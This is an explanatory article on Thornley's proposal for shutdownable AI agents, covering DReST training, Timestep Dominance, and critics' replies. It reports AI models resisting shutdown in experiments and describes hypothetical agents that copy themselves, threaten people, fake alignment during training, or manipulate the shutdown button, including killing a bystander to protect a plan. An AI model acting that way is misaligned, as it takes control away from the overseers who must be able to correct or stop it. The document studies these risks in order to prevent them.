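# Objections to Elliott Thornley's Incomplete Preferences Proposal for Shutdownable AI, and His Replies

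## Thornley's proposal and the claims it rests on

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that pursues goals competently but neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who was at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute when he first wrote about the problem, proposes to solve it by training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. The idea has drawn objections since 2023, most of them in comment threads on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where people discuss AI safety. Thornley has answered many of them in the same threads.

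Thornley, who posts on LessWrong as EJT, published a set of theorems on the difficulty of the shutdown problem in October 2023. *The Shutdown Problem* (February 2024) set out his proposal in full, and a July 2024 paper reported the first experiments. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) turned the argument into a chain of proofs, which Thornley shared on the forums that September. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (June 2026), by Thornley, carissacullen and colleagues, extended the experiments to language models. Thornley first called his proposal the Incomplete Preferences Proposal. He now calls it the POST-Agents Proposal and has updated the name in the LessWrong copy of *The Shutdown Problem*.

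### Why an agent might resist

Much of the discussion goes back to a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. It describes "corrigible" agents, which would tolerate attempts to alter them or turn them off, would not deceive their programmers, would repair broken safety measures, and would preserve the programmers' control as the system changed. Thornley's goal is narrower. He assumes there is a shutdown button and wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses it, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition makes the problem hard, since an inert machine meets the others. It also matters in practice, because if the only safe designs are useless, some developer may build a useful one that is unsafe.

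Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why an agent might resist shutdown: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Companies train agents to find effective strategies and work around setbacks, and for many goals, an effective strategy includes staying switched on. Agents with web access, robot limbs or a way to write to people would also have the means to resist. They could copy themselves to new servers, make threats or hide their bad behaviour. Removing those tools would remove much of the agents' value, so Thornley looks for a way to change their preferences instead.

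Two such changes are more obvious than his. Developers could try to build agents that always do what humans want, or they could train agents to be strongly averse to tampering with the button. Thornley thinks training in an aversion is worth trying but doubts that it can give real assurance, for reasons that apply to both ideas. Trainers may reward the wrong behaviour because they fail to spot it (reward misspecification). Even with correct rewards, the agent may learn something other than the intended goal, such as an aversion to only the tampering methods that came up in training (goal misgeneralisation). And an agent that understands its situation may fake the desired goal during training to keep the one it has (deceptive alignment).

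The strength of this motive is disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Survival could serve one goal and damage another, so we can't infer what the agent will probably do without specifying its goals and their weights. Thorstad is also cautious about the experimental evidence. In a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, thirteen leading models worked through maths problems and were told partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. Three of them (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4) circumvented the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to comply.

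Thorstad mainly targets the claim that it would be difficult to build competent agents that accept shutdown when their actions threaten an existential catastrophe. Thornley's project can rest on a weaker claim, that there is a serious chance some capable agents will end up with goals that favour staying on. Thorstad's criticism still bears on whether the proposal is worth adopting, because a remedy that reduces performance is harder to justify the rarer resistance to shutdown is, or the easier it is to remove by other means.

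### Preference, indifference and preferential gaps

Thornley uses "preference" in a deliberately thin sense. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X over Y in a choice between the two. This implies nothing about feelings, or about a judgement somewhere inside the system that X is better. X and Y can be actions; they can be trajectories, meaning possible lives of the agent; or they can be lotteries, meaning probability distributions over trajectories. An agent that would sometimes choose X and sometimes choose Y lacks a preference between them. (Thornley contrasts this with another usage, which he connects with posts by John Wentworth and David Lorell, on which an agent lacks a preference when it would not trade either option for the other and so sticks with whichever it has.)

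An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent. For example, you would have no preference between two identical envelopes that each hold three dollar bills, but adding a dollar to one would make you prefer it, and removing a dollar from one would make you prefer the other. Thornley calls any option that the agent prefers to X a "sweetening" of X, and any option that it likes less than X a "souring" of X. An agent is indifferent between two options when it has no preference between them, but every sweetening or souring of either would give it one.

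Suppose you are choosing between careers as an accountant and a clown, at salaries that leave you with no preference. Raising either salary by a dollar a year probably would not give you one. This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after at least some sweetening or souring of either option.

The example supports the claim that such gaps are possible, but Thornley's agents need gaps that no improvement can close, however large. He concedes that an extra billion dollars would persuade almost anyone to become a clown, though he sees no reason why gaps, if they are possible at all, should have a maximum size, and he says experiments could check this. That seems right as a point about coherence, but the human case offers little guide to whether gaps of this kind would be natural or stable in a trained system.

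### The trouble with complete preferences

An agent has complete preferences if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley gives a short proof that such an agent will almost inevitably have preferences about when it shuts down.

Take an agent whose job is to make money, and consider two long trajectories, one in which it makes $1 and one in which it makes $2. It had better prefer the second. If it had no preferences between trajectories of the same length, it would pick among them at random and be no use to anyone. Now bring in some short trajectory, in which the button gets pressed earlier. The agent can lack a preference between the short trajectory and at most one of the long ones:

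- Suppose it lacks a preference between the short trajectory and the $1 trajectory. With complete preferences, this must be indifference, which any sweetening breaks. The $2 trajectory is a sweetening of the $1 trajectory, so the agent prefers it to the short one.
- Suppose instead that it lacks a preference between the short trajectory and the $2 trajectory. The $1 trajectory is a souring of the $2 trajectory, so the agent prefers the short one to it.

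Adding long trajectories worth $3, $4 and so on makes the problem worse, because the short trajectory can tie with only one of them. The agent will prefer every long trajectory worth more than the tied one to the short trajectory, and will prefer the short trajectory to every long one worth less.

Such preferences plausibly give the agent a reason to interfere with the button. When it prefers the longer life, it gains by making early shutdown less likely. When it prefers the shorter one, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose, which is less dangerous but makes it a poor worker. The 2023 theorems formalise this link between preferences and behaviour. In the version that Thorstad restates, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or press it, and these actions change only the probability of shutdown. Given six assumptions,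 an agent that prefers what it expects with the button unpressed will reliably choose prevention. Most of the assumptions seem sensible, such as that preferences are transitive and that the agent thinks ahead. The exception is the assumption that the agent does not mind tampering in itself. Training the agent to be averse to tampering would make that assumption false, but Thornley drops completeness instead.

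### POST and Timestep Dominance

The proposal's core condition is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent may have preferences between trajectories of the same length, but it has a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory's length is the time at which someone presses the shutdown button, and "never" counts as a length. The money-making agent can still prefer $2 to $1 when both trajectories are long. But no sum of money will make it prefer a long trajectory to a short one or the reverse, and the proof above no longer holds.

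POST concerns trajectories, but an agent in the world can rarely choose a trajectory outright, because its actions only change the probabilities of different ones. Thornley therefore adds a second rule, Timestep Dominance, and introduces it with an example. A number measures how far the agent achieves its goals at each timestep before shutdown. The agent can Leave the shutdown button alone or Block it. If it Leaves the button alone, it gets 1 at the first step and has a 90% chance of being shut down at step 2. If shutdown comes at step 3 instead, it gets a further 2. Blocking uses up resources, so the agent gets 0 at the first step, but the chance of shutdown at step 2 falls to 10%.

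| Option | Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Block | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected utility chooses by the last column, so it blocks the button. Leave is better by 1 in each of the other two columns, but Block has the higher expected utility only because it makes the longer life, which has the larger total, more likely.

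Under Timestep Dominance, the agent compares options one shutdown time at a time. Option X timestep-dominates option Y if, conditional on shutdown at each time, X's expected total is at least as high as Y's, and for some time it is higher. For the comparison to make sense, both options must leave some chance of shutdown at the same set of times. An agent that obeys the rule, a TD-agent, prefers X whenever X timestep-dominates Y. Leave beats Block by 1 to 0 at step 2 and by 3 to 2 at step 3, so the TD-agent leaves the button alone. The comparison doesn't depend on the probabilities of the two shutdown times. Thornley and colleagues later wrote test questions for language models on the same pattern, in which tampering raises the expected score but lowers the score at each length.

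Readers who know some decision theory may suspect a fallacy here. Thornley discusses a well-known case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character offers to protect your parked car for $10. Whether you come back to an intact windshield or a smashed one, you will wish you had kept the money. It would still be foolish not to pay, because paying makes a smashed windshield far less likely. Thornley replies that the reasoning against paying goes wrong only because you prefer paying and having an intact windshield to keeping the money and having a smashed one. His agent has no preference of that kind. It has a gap between a total of 2 with shutdown at step 3 and a total of 1 with shutdown at step 2, because those trajectories differ in length.

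The reply works, but it makes Timestep Dominance depend heavily on POST. An agent that followed Timestep Dominance while preferring longer lives would be making the car owner's mistake, and would seem to have a reason to abandon the rule.

In 2024 Thornley treated Timestep Dominance as something to train for separately, with POST making the training easier. By 2025 he had an argument that derives its successor, Neutrality, from POST with few further assumptions. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to decide which of five flavours you receive, and you have no preference among them. If the server offered to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice for a dollar, you would decline. Thornley generalises that a competent agent that lacks a preference between some outcomes will prefer not to pay to shift probability among them. Combined with a version of POST that covers lotteries, this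 yields Neutrality: the agent never pays costs to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown.

The same paper addresses the worry that an agent with no preference about shutdown times would choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. It would do so if each option guaranteed a different shutdown time. In Leave versus Block, as in nearly any realistic choice, both shutdown times remain possible whatever the agent does, so the agent chooses by comparing the options at each shutdown time.

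### The disputed premises

The proposal needs four further claims to get from these definitions to a useful agent that is safe to switch off. Critics have contested each claim, and the proposal fails if any one is badly wrong.

1. Training can produce the gaps. Thornley's method, a reward function called DReST, pays the agent less for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, so that it learns to vary its choice. He takes the variation as a sign that the agent lacks a preference. On his definition of preference this is true by stipulation, and he acknowledges that the definition leaves the important question open: whether an agent that varies its choices in this way will also refuse to pay for a later shutdown.

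2. The gaps last. A familiar argument holds that incomplete preferences expose an agent to choosing options that are worse by its own lights, and that capable agents will therefore fill in whatever preferences are missing. Thornley answers that an agent can avoid such losses and keep its gaps, if it chooses in the right way. He grants that filling the gaps would also avoid the losses, and that some agents may come to act as if they had done so, a process known as trammelling.

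3. Not resisting always timestep-dominates resisting. The thought is that resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. In Leave versus Block, that cost is the single unit lost at the first step, and the result hangs on it. If blocking were free, the two options would tie at both shutdown times and Timestep Dominance would no longer rule Block out. In 2024 Thornley stated the premise for all cases. The corresponding condition in the 2025 paper is called Resisting Shutdown is Costly, and there Thornley claims only that it holds in almost all situations.

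4. The agent stays useful. Timestep Dominance eliminates some options and does not rank the ones that remain, so a TD-agent needs some further principle before it can do a job well. In early 2024 Thornley and his collaborator Sami Petersen were still working out what that principle should be. The 2025 paper supplies one, Neutrality+, under which the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. Critics can then ask what else an agent will get wrong if it ignores those probabilities.

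## Can training produce agents with no preference about when they are shut down?

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries things out and an algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Thornley's one change to this kind of training is Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

### How DReST works

Trainers put the agent in an environment where its actions affect when it is shut down. For example, a pop-up might let it change the shutdown time by choosing "Yes" or "No". The agent goes through this environment several times, and the trainers erase its memory after each episode, so it can't tell which episode it is in. In each episode it earns the usual reward for doing its job well. In the 2024 version, Thornley multiplies that reward by λ^n, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1 and n is the number of earlier episodes in the series in which the agent chose a trajectory of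 the same length.

Suppose that λ is 0.9, that there are ten episodes and two possible lengths, and that the ordinary reward is always 1. An agent that chooses the same length every time earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹, or about 6.5. If it chooses at random with equal odds, each earlier episode has a 50% chance of matching the current one, which multiplies the expected reward by 0.95. The total is then 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹, or about 8.0. An agent that chooses one length 70% of the time earns about 7.8. Strictly alternating would earn the most, about 8.2, but an agent with no memory of earlier episodes can't alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random with equal odds and then do the best work it can within that length.

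The later papers adjust the formula. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the journal version of the 2024 experiments, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) use λ^(n − E/k), where E is the number of earlier episodes and k the number of available lengths. The agent gets a bonus for choosing a length it has chosen fewer than E/k times, which is each length's share under an even split, and a penalty for one it has chosen more often. They also divide the ordinary reward by the most the agent could have earned at the chosen length, so that the agent doesn't favour longer trajectories simply because they offer more reward. They prove that, in any series of more than one episode, every policy that maximises expected reward varies its choice of length as evenly as possible and does as well as possible at each length, though training may not find such a policy.

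### From random choice to lack of preference

Thornley counts an agent as lacking a preference between options if it chooses between them randomly, so the dispute is about whether such an agent will also refuse to give anything up to change the odds of an earlier or later shutdown.

A commenter on Thornley's 2024 post described an agent that would do very well under DReST and still kill someone to protect its plans. In the example, the agent chooses late in the episode whether to stop or continue for another ten steps, but a short run requires different preparation from a long one. The agent therefore does best if it picks a length at random at the start and spends the whole episode on the plan that suits that length. If a bystander might press the button and spoil the plan, the agent has a reason to kill him. It would incur no penalty, because it still varies its lengths evenly across episodes.

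Thornley accepted the point and suggested that a version of a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good would apply. Good showed that a rational agent never expects to do worse by getting free information before it decides. Here the agent gains from knowing early how long it will have, and it can know this by deciding the matter itself. Thornley added that trainers could at least detect this. The activations in a neural network's final layer indicate how strongly it favours each action, so if the agent had already decided, its activations for "Yes" and "No" would be unequal when the pop-up appeared. He proposed replacing the λ^n reward at that moment with supervised learning, in which trainers would directly give the network the correct output, equal activation for "Yes" and "No".

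This would remove the agent's reason to commit early, because it couldn't carry out its commitment when the choice arrived. But it requires trainers to know which moments are choices about how long the agent runs. They know this when the choice is a pop-up, and it is much harder to tell when the agent's lifespan depends on many ordinary, unlabelled actions.

The example also reveals a gap in a later defence of the same step. Thornley and colleagues consider an agent that chooses randomly between lengths but gives something up to shift the odds when it gets the chance. They compare it to a person who freely decides to settle something with a coin flip and then pays to bias the coin. They expect the rest of an advanced agent's training to remove this behaviour because it is self-defeating. The commenter's agent, however, chooses randomly first and then gives something up to protect the result.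 That isn't self-defeating, and ordinary training for competence would tend to encourage it.

Another commenter objected that an agent can choose randomly without having incomplete preferences. In Thompson sampling, a standard technique for learning under uncertainty, an agent picks each option with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Thornley answered that random choice is enough for a lack of preference in his sense. He added that, whatever we call it, random choice makes it easier to train the agent to obey Timestep Dominance. The second point matters more, and whether it holds depends on why the agent randomises. An agent that varied its lengths because it was unsure which was better could start giving things up to get the better one as soon as it found out.

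Thornley raises a related worry himself. A neural network always gives the same output for the same input, and randomness enters only when the system converts that output into probabilities and samples an action from them. One might doubt that randomness added so late is evidence of what the agent wants. Thornley replies that ordinary training will teach agents the rule behind his ice cream example, which is not to pay to shift probability between options they choose between randomly. For example, if an agent sent to fetch coffee bribed the barista to raise its chance of getting one of two identical cups, it would waste its trainers' money, and they would give it less reward. He expects agents trained on many such tasks to learn the rule in general.

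The argument is plausible for equally good coffee cups, but an agent would prefer a slightly better one. Thornley needs the rule to hold even when the choice is between a short life that earns $1 and a long one that earns $1 million, and an agent trained on ordinary tasks has learned that this difference matters. He also proposes penalising agents directly for spending resources to change when they are likely to be shut down, then checking their behaviour in environments they haven't seen.

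Charlie Steiner, another LessWrong commenter, asked how an agent trained with DReST would behave if its reward at each step were the number of paperclips it has. The agent can buy paperclips, invest in factories, or try to take over the world, which would yield the most paperclips over short, medium and long periods respectively. It can also spend resources to prevent a shutdown, or shut itself down. Posting as EJT, Thornley replied that if each action has a certain outcome, the agent will choose randomly between lengths and make as many paperclips as it can in the time chosen. If outcomes are uncertain, as they will be in real use, it won't take either of the shutdown actions when doing so would mean fewer paperclips at any length. It will choose among the other three actions based on how many paperclips each offers.

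Thornley's reply addresses the shutdown actions but does not rule out a takeover. He accepts that an agent may have bad goals within a given trajectory length, because his aim is to let people switch such an agent off. But the first half of his answer also describes an agent that settles on a length and then follows the best plan for it, and the bystander example depends on that behavior.

### Would the lesson generalise?

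Even if DReST works in training, the agent must behave the same way in situations unlike those it was trained on. In an exchange under the 2024 post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that Timestep Dominance would have to generalise from toy environments to the complexity of the real world. If developers could make preferences generalise that far, he added, they could instead make AI safe by training it to be honest. Thornley therefore has to show that his rules are easier to instil than honesty.

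Thornley thinks that training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) avoids a problem with training them to be honest. To reward honesty reliably, trainers have to know the truth. If they train on easy questions, the AI may learn to report the truth, but it may equally learn to report what its trainers believe. They can't train it out of the second rule, because they can't pick out the cases in which their own beliefs are false. With POST, trainers can measure how long a trajectory lasts, so if they suspect that the agent has learned some other rule, they can add situations in which the two rules lead to different behavior and reward the behavior that fits POST.

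Greenblatt answered that POST has the same weakness in the cases that matter most. An agent could learn not to care about shutdown while humans are in control, and behave differently once it has done something catastrophic. He asked what would happen when the AI could seize vast power and humans no longer understood what was going on. Trainers can't safely stage such a situation to include it in training. Thornley did not reply to this in the thread. The advantage he claims for POST over honesty is real in situations that trainers can construct, but smaller where the stakes are highest.

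Greenblatt also doubted that POST and Timestep Dominance would be simple for an AI to learn, and asked whether breeding humans selectively for them would work. Thornley replied that any capable agent will keep track of how long it stays operational, so it only has to compare outcomes on that feature and choose randomly when they differ. Timestep Dominance then follows from POST and a principle that he expects capable agents to satisfy anyway, which is to prefer an option that is at least as good within every group of comparable outcomes and better within one. He rejected the breeding comparison because evolution selects genes that build brains, whereas AI training adjusts the network itself, and said that one could hardly breed an animal to predict the next word of a text. Greenblatt answered that he had not meant that the two processes were alike, but that if the rules would generalise in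 one and not the other, Thornley was assuming something specific about AI training that he had yet to defend.

Timestep Dominance also requires an agent to compare its options conditional on shutdown at each possible time, however unlikely. For example, an agent considering something outrageous must work out what would follow if humans saw it and still left the agent running for years. Greenblatt thought it unnatural for an AI to care about such strange cases, which it would never have met in training. Thornley replied that in practice trainers would penalise agents for giving up something of value to change the odds of shutdown. An agent might first learn a rule of thumb against doing this, and later, on reflection, adopt Timestep Dominance as the cleaner principle behind it. He added that agents that maximise expected utility must also consider remote possibilities, and can use similar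 shortcuts. Greenblatt accepted this about an agent's abilities but not its motives, because an AI trained to make paperclips might also stop wanting them in very different circumstances.

Thornley's rule uses the agent's own probabilities, and Greenblatt thought this would make the rule harder to instil, since trainers can't read an agent's beliefs. Thornley replies that trainers need to know very little about those beliefs. An agent that does well in training must have learned that resisting shutdown uses up resources it could have spent on its task, and knowing this is enough for trainers to tell which choices to penalise. His reply seems right for the environments used in training.

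The last dispute concerned deception. Thornley plans to start training for POST at the start of reinforcement learning, before the agent is likely to have goals worth hiding. He thinks trainers can then instil Timestep Dominance without being fooled, because an agent that doesn't prefer longer lives has nothing to gain by pretending to satisfy it. Greenblatt objected that further training could change the agent's preferences after it had learned POST, and that the agent could then fake the old behaviour. Developers might respond by continuing the training throughout deployment, but DReST requires them to replay exactly the same situation many times, which may be possible only in a laboratory. Thornley left these points unanswered too. Greenblatt also said he could construct a counterexample to the reward scheme, but did not give it.

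The commenter martinkunev doubted that the training would carry over from words to actions. An AI rewarded for its answers to questions about shutdown may learn only which answers to give, and still cut the wire to the shutdown button when it gets the chance. EJT replied that the questions were quick examples, and that real training should cover as wide a range of ways to influence shutdown as possible, so that little in deployment would be new. He conceded that some reliance on generalisation would remain. He also argued that "don't pay to shift probability between lengths" is simpler than "don't manipulate shutdown", because what counts as manipulation depends on what humans want.

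martinkunev also thought that a model might understand its own situation before reinforcement learning began, which would be early enough for it to deceive its trainers. Thornley agreed that it might have the understanding but thought it would still lack the long-term goals that make deception worthwhile. That is an empirical bet about how developers train models, and it weakens if earlier stages of training already instil such goals.

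### What the experiments show

The first experiments used gridworlds, small mazes in which an agent moves one square at a time. In the main example, an episode lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The maze has coins worth 1, 2 and 3. The agent does best by collecting the 2 in a short episode and the 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, each for 131,072 episodes in series of 64. They used an algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, because methods that estimate the value of each action and take the best one don't learn to choose randomly.

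They scored the agents on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the average share of coins the agent collects, out of those available at the length it chose. The ordinary agents scored 0.20 for neutrality, which corresponds to choosing one length about 97% of the time, and 0.94 for usefulness. The DReST agents scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. They took about as long as the ordinary agents to learn to collect coins, since every episode trained both neutrality and usefulness.

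The results show that DReST can teach simple agents to choose randomly between trajectory lengths with little extra training. The experiments don't test the bystander objection, because nobody else in the maze can interfere with the button. They also don't test whether agents that choose randomly would refuse to give anything up for better odds, because an agent in these mazes determines the length by its own moves and has no odds to shift.

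In real tasks, trainers won't know the most an agent could earn at each length, so they can't divide by it exactly. In a separate test, Thornley and colleagues dropped the division and varied the value of one coin while the other stayed at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10, though an agent that picks one length 89% of the time also scores 0.5. They reply that even a lopsided random chooser would work against its own aims by giving something up to shift the odds further, and that a lower λ would keep neutrality high over a wider range of coin values.

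In the 2026 follow-up, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues moved to neural networks. They report that agents trained with DReST generalise to being neutral and useful. With two common algorithms, PPO and A2C, DReST agents scored 11% and 18% higher on usefulness, respectively, than agents trained with an ordinary reward. The researchers also used DReST to fine-tune two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested them in a setting unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when they were shut down.

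| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown, before and after DReST | Share of prompts on which paying was the likeliest choice, before and after DReST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

This is the most direct evidence so far on the disputed step from random choice to refusing to pay. It counts against the Thompson-sampling objection and the worry about late randomness, because models that learned to vary their lengths also became much less willing to pay to change them. But an agent that obeyed Timestep Dominance would never pay. Qwen rarely favoured paying after training, yet its average of 0.30 means it must still have given paying a probability of at least 10% on nearly half the prompts, so a model that samples its actions would often resist.

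The test does little to address martinkunev's objection, since the models were responding to written prompts and had no wire to cut. It doesn't address Greenblatt's main concerns either. It is some evidence that the training generalises beyond the training examples, but models of this size can't seize power, and the results don't show what further training would do to their preferences.

Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness can give the same score to agents that collect different numbers of coins. In a maze he describes, an agent has two steps, or five if it presses a button, and can collect more coins in the longer run. An agent that always presses the button and one that presses it half the time both get a perfect score if they collect as many coins as possible at each length, although the first collects more on average. Adding coins to the longer run can make this difference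 as large as we like without changing either score. In the main gridworld, an agent that always collected the coin worth 3 would average 3, while one that chose equally often between that coin and the one worth 2 would average 2.5.

Thornley and colleagues deliberately avoided scoring agents by total coins, because a perfect score would then have required always pressing the button. That would be a preference for the longer life, which they want to avoid. This justifies using their measure to check for POST, but "useful" is a misleading name for what it measures. The gains of 11% and 18% don't show that the DReST agents collected more coins overall.

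## Would the gaps last, and do other designs avoid the problem?

Even if training produces an agent with no preference about when it shuts down, the agent might lose this trait as it plans further ahead and finds better ways to get what it wants. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that capable agents will be under pressure to fill in their missing preferences.

### Wentworth's two-level argument

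In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023), Wentworth infers an agent's preferences from what it will spend resources to bring about. Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which nobody presses the shutdown button, with A2 better for the agent's goals, and let B1 be an outcome in which someone does. To be useful, the agent must spend resources on turning A1 into A2. But we don't want it to spend anything on turning B1 into A1 or A2, or either of them into B1. As in Thornley's proof about the money-making agent, complete preferences can't fit this pattern, because an agent that prefers A2 to A1 could be indifferent between B1 and only one of them. The agent's preferences must therefore be incomplete.

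The second level is the worrying one. An agent with these preferences can do better by its own standards if it makes two swaps together:

| | A1 (no press, worse) | A2 (no press, better) | B1 (press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| After moving 20 points from A1 to B1 | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| After moving 20 points from B1 to A2 | 30% | 20% | 50% |

The chance of a press is 50% at both the start and the end, so the agent has made no net trade between outcomes it can't compare. It has replaced some A1 with A2, which it prefers, but it has done so by manipulating the button. Thornley's collaborator Sami Petersen coined the term "trammelling" for this way of coming to act as if the gaps were filled.

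One commenter asked why this matters if the chance of a press stays the same. Another answered that the point of a button is to let people decide when to press it. An AI that causes a press they don't want and prevents one they do want takes that decision from them in both cases.

Wentworth once thought that gaps were harmless. He imagined an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, anchovy or mushroom, and never trades it for the other. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), a response to an early version of Thornley's proposal, Wentworth and David Lorell report that Nate Soares changed Wentworth's mind. An agent that always keeps what it has will refuse to swap A1 for B1, even if it could later swap B1 for A2, which it prefers to A1. It could avoid this loss by committing in advance to both trades, but it would then behave more like an agent with complete preferences.

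### Do gaps lead to losses?

A related argument uses a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off. Suppose the agent has A2 and trades it for B1, since it has no preference between them. It also has no preference between B1 and A1, so it may then trade B1 for A1, which it likes less than A2.

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley replies that such arguments depend on the assumption, probably false, that an agent ignores options it has already turned down. The agent could instead follow what he calls the Caprice Rule and never choose anything it likes less than an option it turned down earlier. Under this rule, it would keep B1 after giving up A2.

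The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who wrote a book on money pumps, objects that this agent has no reason to keep B1. By the time it chooses between B1 and A1, A2 is no longer available, and A1 is no worse than any remaining option. Thornley answers that he is asking what advanced agents will do, which may differ from what rationality requires. This seems enough for his purpose, because if following the rule saves an agent from losses, training may well instil it whether or not philosophers can justify it.

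Petersen gave the idea a formal basis in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, an agent looks ahead and rules out any plan that leads to something worse than another available plan would. Suppose it can take A1 now or move on to a choice between A2 and B1. It won't take A1, because A2 is better, but it may end up with either A2 or B1. Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, even when they are uncertain about what will happen.

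Petersen's theorem removes one pressure on an agent to fill its preferential gaps, because the agent can keep them and avoid money pumps by following a special rule. But the theorem gives the agent no reason to keep the gaps, since filling them would protect it from money pumps just as well. Whether the gaps last therefore depends on what training does to them.

### Would the agent act as if the gaps were gone?

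Petersen also argues that his rule causes little trammelling. His analogy for the agent is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean it preferred hay all along. In his view, trammelling occurs only if the set of options the agent is willing to choose gets smaller.

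By this standard, Petersen argues, an agent that has considered all the possibilities is never trammelled. An agent that encounters possibilities it had overlooked may be trammelled, but only if they bring new outcomes, and only up to a limit. If outcomes are sorted into groups so that the agent can compare them within a group but not across groups, at least one option from each group remains open. In Thornley's proposal, each trajectory length would form such a group. Petersen did not work out what happens when the agent overlooks possibilities and chance events also affect the outcome.

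Wentworth replied that this "frontloads all the trammelling". He pictured an agent that picks a plan at startup and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. It would ensure either that the shutdown button was pressed or that it wasn't, and stop its operators from changing the result. For the shutdown problem, he cared about what the agent would do, so it didn't help that the agent could have picked another plan.

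Petersen answered that one choice reveals little about preferences. An agent offered A1, A2 and B1 might take B1 today and A2 tomorrow, so taking B1 once doesn't show that it prefers B1. An agent willing to take either also has no reason to shift probability from one to the other. He agreed that this alone wouldn't make the agent safe and relied on Thornley's other rules for that, though he had not yet modelled an agent that followed all of them.

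Another commenter objected that if an agent never passes up a gain, starts with A1, and can see that it could trade A1 for B1 and then B1 for A2, it has to make the first trade. For example, an AI might arrange to restart under better conditions and then let people shut it down to avoid detection. Petersen replied that the agent would still be free to stop at B1. That is true under his rule, but it does little to reassure operators who need the agent to leave the button alone throughout.

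Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, had a similar dispute with Thornley about whether anyone could distinguish these agents from agents that maximise utility. Thornley replied that it was possible. Outside a money pump, an agent that follows the Caprice Rule can reliably choose A2 over A1 while choosing randomly between either of them and B1, and no utility function fits that pattern. Gillen explained that he was making the weaker claim that we can always find a utility function that would have produced any single sequence of actions we observe.

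Both are right by their own definitions, but Thornley's is more useful to the agent's operators, who need to predict what it will do next. In Petersen's example, if we treat an agent that chooses randomly between A2 and B1 as indifferent, we will predict that it always chooses B2, an improved version of B1, over A2. An agent with a gap between A2 and B1 would still sometimes choose A2.

Gillen also argued that an agent facing many chance events would need to complete its preferences in advance. He later conceded that he had sometimes confused gaps with indifference and that the argument needed a further assumption. He suggested that an agent that ended up with A1 would regret not becoming the kind of agent that gets A2. But filling the gap would shift some of the agent's chance of A1 to B1 as well as to A2, and the agent doesn't prefer B1 to A1.

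A commenter called Dweomite raised a harder problem. Thornley had suggested that a trammelled agent might reliably choose B1 over A1 without having a preference in the fuller sense, which includes being willing to shift probability towards B1. Dweomite pointed out that such an agent could be money-pumped using lotteries. Suppose the agent gives up A2 and must then choose between two lotteries, one with a 90% chance of A1 and a 10% chance of B1, and the other with a 10% chance of A1 and a 90% chance of B1. If it doesn't care about shifting probability between A1 and B1, it may well take the first lottery and probably end up with A1. To protect itself, the agent has to care about the odds, and caring about the odds of the shutdown button being pressed gives it a reason to influence them.

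### Would trammelling lead to resistance?

In his main reply to Wentworth, Thornley accepts that agents that avoid money pumps will act, in those situations, as if they had completed their preferences. But he argues that trammelling only turns gaps into preferences and can't reverse a preference the agent already has. Under Timestep Dominance, the agent already prefers not resisting shutdown to resisting it, because resistance uses up resources.

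In Leave versus Block, for example, the agent has a gap between a short life worth 1 and a longer life worth 2. Suppose trammelling turned this gap into a preference for the longer life. Thornley says this preference would make the agent choose Block only if the agent first faced a choice between those two lives alone, and later a choice between the full lotteries that contain them. The agent would have to assign the other possible lives a probability of zero at first and a positive probability later. He expects competent agents not to do this, since no evidence can raise a probability from zero under the standard rule for updating beliefs.

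Real agents do come across possibilities they had never considered, and Petersen found some trammelling in that case. Thornley's assumption about beliefs is therefore doubtful. But his argument doesn't depend entirely on it, because a new preference between two particular lives wouldn't automatically override a general rule against resisting.

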